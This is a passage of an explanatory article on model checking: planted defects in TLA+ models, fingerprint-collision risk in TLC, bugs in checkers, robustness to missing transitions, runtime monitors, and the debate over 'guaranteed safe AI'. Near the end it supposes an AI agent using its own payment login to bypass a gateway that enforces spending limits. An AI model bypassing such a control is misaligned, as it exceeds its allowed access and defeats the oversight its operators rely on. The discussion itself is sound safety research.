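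The other defect concerned how OxyMake decides whether to reuse a result, which it does by comparing a key computed from the job's declared inputs. Sérié changed the model so that the same job could get two different keys, as if something undeclared had influenced them, and TLC caught that too. These tests show that the two properties can fail, but not that TLC would find every other defect. A third OxyMake model, which covers cancelled jobs, has no planted defect.

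Zhu and Wang planted a defect that could cost money by allowing refunds after a timeout. Suppose two agents, A and B, may make one payment each from a shared budget of two units. B pays. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling program treats A as having failed and returns A's unit to the budget. B spends that unit too, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments. With the defect in place, TLC found a counterexample at depth 4.

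They also point out that one check in the same model cannot detect duplicated budget units. It confirms that the units always add up to the original total, but the model gives each unit exactly one location, so no state can contain the same unit twice. A separate model does allow duplicates, and a defect planted there turned four units into eight within six states. Because that defect removed two safeguards at once, it does not show whether either one is necessary by itself.

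The UFO³ specification contains several checks that cannot fail. One property requires the task graph to have no cycles, but the function that should look for cycles always returns "true". The deadlock check looks for states with no successor, but the specification includes a step that changes nothing and is possible in every state. This step hides dead ends, like the self-loops discussed earlier.

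A third property is weaker than its description. As described, a running task must be on a currently available device, but the formula requires only that the device is one of the three in the model. The stricter version would fail after two steps, when the system assigns a task and the device then goes offline. Zhang and colleagues disclose that the cycle test is a placeholder but still list the absence of cycles among the properties that hold.

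### Whether the good states are reachable

A model can also be safe only because little happens in it. To rule this out, the modeller can use the checker to test the claim that a desired state is unreachable. The check should fail and produce a counterexample, which is a run that reaches the desired state.

Zhu and Wang checked that an agent in their model could use the rule for combining budgets from two other agents. The model checker TLC found a three-state run in which the agent combined two separate budgets correctly. This shows that the model doesn't prevent double counting simply by never letting agents combine budgets.

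The number of reachable states in UFO³ shows that TLC never reached a state where a task had finished or failed. The queue can be empty, hold one of two kinds of event, or hold one of four ordered pairs, which makes 7 possibilities. The lock that controls editing has 2 settings, and the set of available devices has 8 possible values. Each of the three tasks is either waiting or running on one of three devices, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations. The product, 7 · 2 · 8 · 64, is 7,168, exactly the number that TLC reported, so these combinations account for every reachable state. Tasks never finish or fail because the step that should update a task when its report arrives contains another placeholder. The check therefore covers the assignment of tasks but nothing that happens after a task ends.

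### Two encodings with the same number of states

Writing a model twice can expose mistakes in one version. Zhu and Wang wrote their payment rules in TLA+, the language that TLC reads, and again in JavaScript. A search of each version found 16,592 distinct states. TLC generated 54,477 states and reached depth 29, while the JavaScript program followed 54,476 transitions and reached depth 28. Both differences of one would be explained if TLC also counts the initial state.

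Zhu and Wang call this only a coarse consistency check, because two sets of the same size can have different members. On the lake, the always-up policy reaches the four cells {0, 1, 2, 3}. If a second encoding swaps rows and columns in the moves but not in the map, UP becomes LEFT, and the agent reaches {0, 4, 8, 12}. This set also has four cells, but cell 12 is a hole. Comparing the lists of states, and then the successors of each state, would reveal the difference.

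Even if the two encodings produced identical sets, they could share a misunderstanding. Both come from the same design and give each budget unit one location, so neither can represent a duplicate. Zhu and Wang therefore also ran a working version of the system through ten scenarios, killed its processes nine times at critical moments, and examined the saved records with a checker that shares no code with either encoding. The checker found no violations in these runs and detected the refund defect when they planted it. The runs test real software, but only in ten scenarios.

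### States missed because of hashing

Some programs, such as TLC, save memory by storing a short hash of each state instead of the state itself. TLC's hashes, called fingerprints, have 64 bits. If a new state has the same fingerprint as an earlier one, TLC skips the new state and may also miss states reachable only through it.

To see the effect on the lake, suppose the program uses a deliberately poor hash that stores only the remainder of each cell number after division by 6. Under the goal-seeking policy, it finds cells 0, 4, 8 and 9, with remainders 0, 4, 2 and 3. From cell 9 the agent can also reach cells 10 and 13. Cell 10 has remainder 4, like cell 4, so the program skips it. Cell 13 is new, but its successor 14 has remainder 2, like cell 8, so the program skips that too. The queue is then empty, and the program reports that the policy is safe after finding five cells.

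Replying to McCauliff (2019), in *Fingerprint collision probability?*, the TLC developer Markus Kuppe gives the formula for TLC's estimate of this risk:

d · (g − d) / 2⁶⁴

Here g is the number of states TLC generated and d is the number it counted as distinct. TLC discarded the other g − d as repeats, but each of these could have matched one of up to d stored fingerprints by accident, with a chance of 1 in 2⁶⁴ for each pair.

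The UFO³ run generated 93,633 states, of which 7,168 were distinct. The estimated probability of a fingerprint collision is 7,168 · 86,465 / 2⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is negligible. With 32-bit fingerprints, the estimate would have been 14 per cent. The risk grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If a search with 64-bit fingerprints generates each state three times on average, the estimate is about 0.3 per cent for 166 million distinct states and 11 per cent for a billion.

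Kuppe calls this figure optimistic. TLC also reports a second estimate, based on the distance between the two closest fingerprints. If the risk seems too high, the user can repeat the search with a different hash function. Merz (2025) writes in *Fingerprint collision* that if both searches find the same number of reachable states, the user can be practically sure that neither missed any. Collisions cannot produce false counterexamples, because they only remove states from the search.

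### Errors in model checkers

Repeating the search with another hash does not help if the checker computes the wrong successors. Kuppe (2023), in *Important TLC Bugfix*, reports a rare bug that had been in TLC since its first version. The bug could make TLC compute the wrong initial states or successors, and so miss reachable states. Users could test whether it had affected them by switching off the optimisation responsible and checking whether the number of states changed.

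Another error affected the checking of temporal properties, which concern whole runs, when TLC used several processor threads. According to Kuppe (2024), in *Possible TLC soundness bug when checking temporal properties*, the error had existed since at least 2009, but users were very unlikely to encounter it.

The number of states a model checker finds is sometimes a reason to distrust its result. Adding a possible step to a model should not make the reachable set smaller. In a case that Kuppe (2019) describes in *Why does adding a new step collapse my model*, however, TLC ran for 28 seconds and found only one distinct state after the user added a step. The cause was an error in a recent test build.

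The published algorithm can also be wrong, even if the program implements it correctly. Partial order reduction saves time by not exploring every order of steps that do not affect each other. Siegel (2019), in *What's wrong with on-the-fly partial order reduction*, found counterexamples to a standard version that had been in print for over twenty years and was used in popular model checkers.

Researchers also look for such errors by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and uncovered errors in major commercial programs that check whether a hardware design matches its description in C. Companies rely on these commercial programs when they approve designs for production.

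It is unclear how much harm errors in checkers do. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* questions how dangerous they are. An error matters only if it hides a real fault, and many of the known errors are rare. But about 3 per cent of the certificates in the 2024 hardware competition were wrong, so errors do occur in ordinary use. Where a checker can produce a proof certificate, a reader can verify it separately and no longer has to trust the search.

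### Transitions missing from the model

None of these tests shows whether the model describes the real system. Sérié makes this easier to judge by listing what the OxyMake proofs assume next to what they establish. The proofs assume, for example, that the database saves each group of changes either completely or not at all. This holds on a local disk but not on network file systems such as NFS, where file locking is unreliable, so users who put their project on a shared drive lose the guarantee. A larger gap is that OxyMake's scheduler does not yet use the protocol for claiming jobs that TLC checked, so two sessions that need the same job will both run it.

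Shih and colleagues measure how well a safety proof withstands changes to the model. They call a set of added transitions robust if the system stays safe with all of them present. Their measure is the collection of maximal robust sets, which stop being robust if any other candidate transition is added. Only additions matter for safety, since removing a transition cannot make a new state reachable. A changed transition counts as one removal and one addition.

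There can be more than one maximal robust set. Under the always-up policy, adding a transition from cell 3 to the goal is harmless. Adding a transition from the goal to the hole at cell 5 is also harmless on its own, because the agent never reaches the goal. Together, the two transitions lead the agent into the hole, so no robust set contains both.

Language models proposed the candidate transitions, and Shih and colleagues judged by hand which of them were physically feasible:

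| System | GPT-5.2: proposed (feasible) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: proposed (feasible) | Proposed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cell | 18 (16) | 26 (14) | 14 |
| Therac-25 | 9 (6) | 21 (8) | 6 |
| Alternating bit protocol | 16 (10) | 168 (60) | 5 |

With GPT-5.2's candidates, the manufacturing cell had one maximal robust set of 15 transitions and the Therac-25 had one of 7. The alternating bit protocol, which labels messages with 0 and 1 in turn so that the receiver can detect losses and repeats, had two maximal sets with 8 transitions. These included lost, duplicated and corrupted messages, which are exactly the faults the protocol's designers intended it to withstand, so the result supports the method.

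The program tests every subset of the candidates, which means 262,144 subsets for 18 candidates, 67 million for 26, and about 4 × 10⁵⁰ for 168. The runs with 26 and 168 candidates hit the 24-hour limit. An engineer who only wants to know whether a proof still holds with all the plausible faults can add them all at once and run a single check.

The candidate lists can be incomplete, which is a more serious limitation. For the alternating bit protocol, Claude proposed at least 55 feasible transitions that GPT-5.2 missed. A system that withstands every fault on one list may therefore still fail under a fault that the list omits.

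### Comparing the model with the running system

A monitor can compare the log with the model while the system is still running. It must translate each log entry into a state of the model. Once it finds a transition that isn't in the model, the proof no longer covers the rest of the run.

The translation is difficult in practice, and almost no existing systems were designed for it. ahelwer.ca's *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) explains that logs need a lot of processing and that even deciding when the program should record an event is surprisingly complex. The article favours deterministic simulation, which runs the whole program under full control so testers can repeat a run exactly or return to a saved state and try something else. The open-source tools for this are immature, and those that run a program on one processor core cannot reproduce every error that occurs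 on several.

A monitor may also raise the alarm too late to guarantee safety. Suppose the always-up agent on the lake unexpectedly moves from cell 0 to cell 4. The monitor detects this at once, but no policy starting from cell 4 can rule out a fall. If the agent keeps choosing UP, it falls into a hole with probability 1/2. Switching to the least risky commands lowers this to 1/28. If the unexpected step had led straight into a hole, the monitor could only have recorded the fall. Monitoring therefore works best when the system has a safe fallback and the unsafe states are several steps away.

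### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using proofs of this general kind for advanced AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. These correspond to the transition relation, the unsafe set and the model checker, although the world model may include probabilities and the proof may only limit the chance of harm.

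The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof establishes facts about symbols, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model accurately. To prove that a new molecule will not harm anyone, for example, we would need a model of human biology far better than any that exists. The cases above support this concern on a much smaller scale. OxyMake's guarantee can fail because of the disk type, and the Therac-25 model left out an ordinary operator mistake.

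The model does not have to be accurate, as long as it includes everything that can really happen. This principle, called over-approximation, is sound, but a model that allowed for everything people might do with an AI's advice would probably let us prove as little as the lake model that allows every action.

Another reply is to limit what the AI can do until a small model is enough. Moon and Varshney's proof does this by restricting the agent to four types of action. Zhu and Wang's budget rules are similar. Their guarantee for a running system depends on nine stated assumptions, including that every payment passes through a gateway that can enforce a maximum charge. An agent with its own login to the payment service could bypass the gateway, and the guarantee would not apply. Assumptions like these are much easier to check than a model of the world, but the guarantee is narrower.

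Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work, and evidence increasingly supports this for proofs. In 2025 Peled and colleagues used language models to find invariants for circuits, and in 2026 Cao and colleagues extended this to distributed protocols. ahelwer.ca calls the progress in automated theorem proving in the summer of 2026 "fairly astonishing". Developers can now pay a company for a decent chance of a correctness proof for their system. The proof may be incomprehensible, but that matters little if they trust the program that checks it.

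Making proofs easier to produce does not answer the objection about the world model, because a proof about the wrong model is just as misleading when a machine writes it. Progress on the world model is slower. In Shih and colleagues' study, language models found realistic faults that the original models lacked, but they differed in which ones they included, even for the Therac-25's operator, whose model has only four states. The proofs of 2025 and 2026 cover circuits, protocols, budgets and tool calls, but not what people do after they read an AI's answer.
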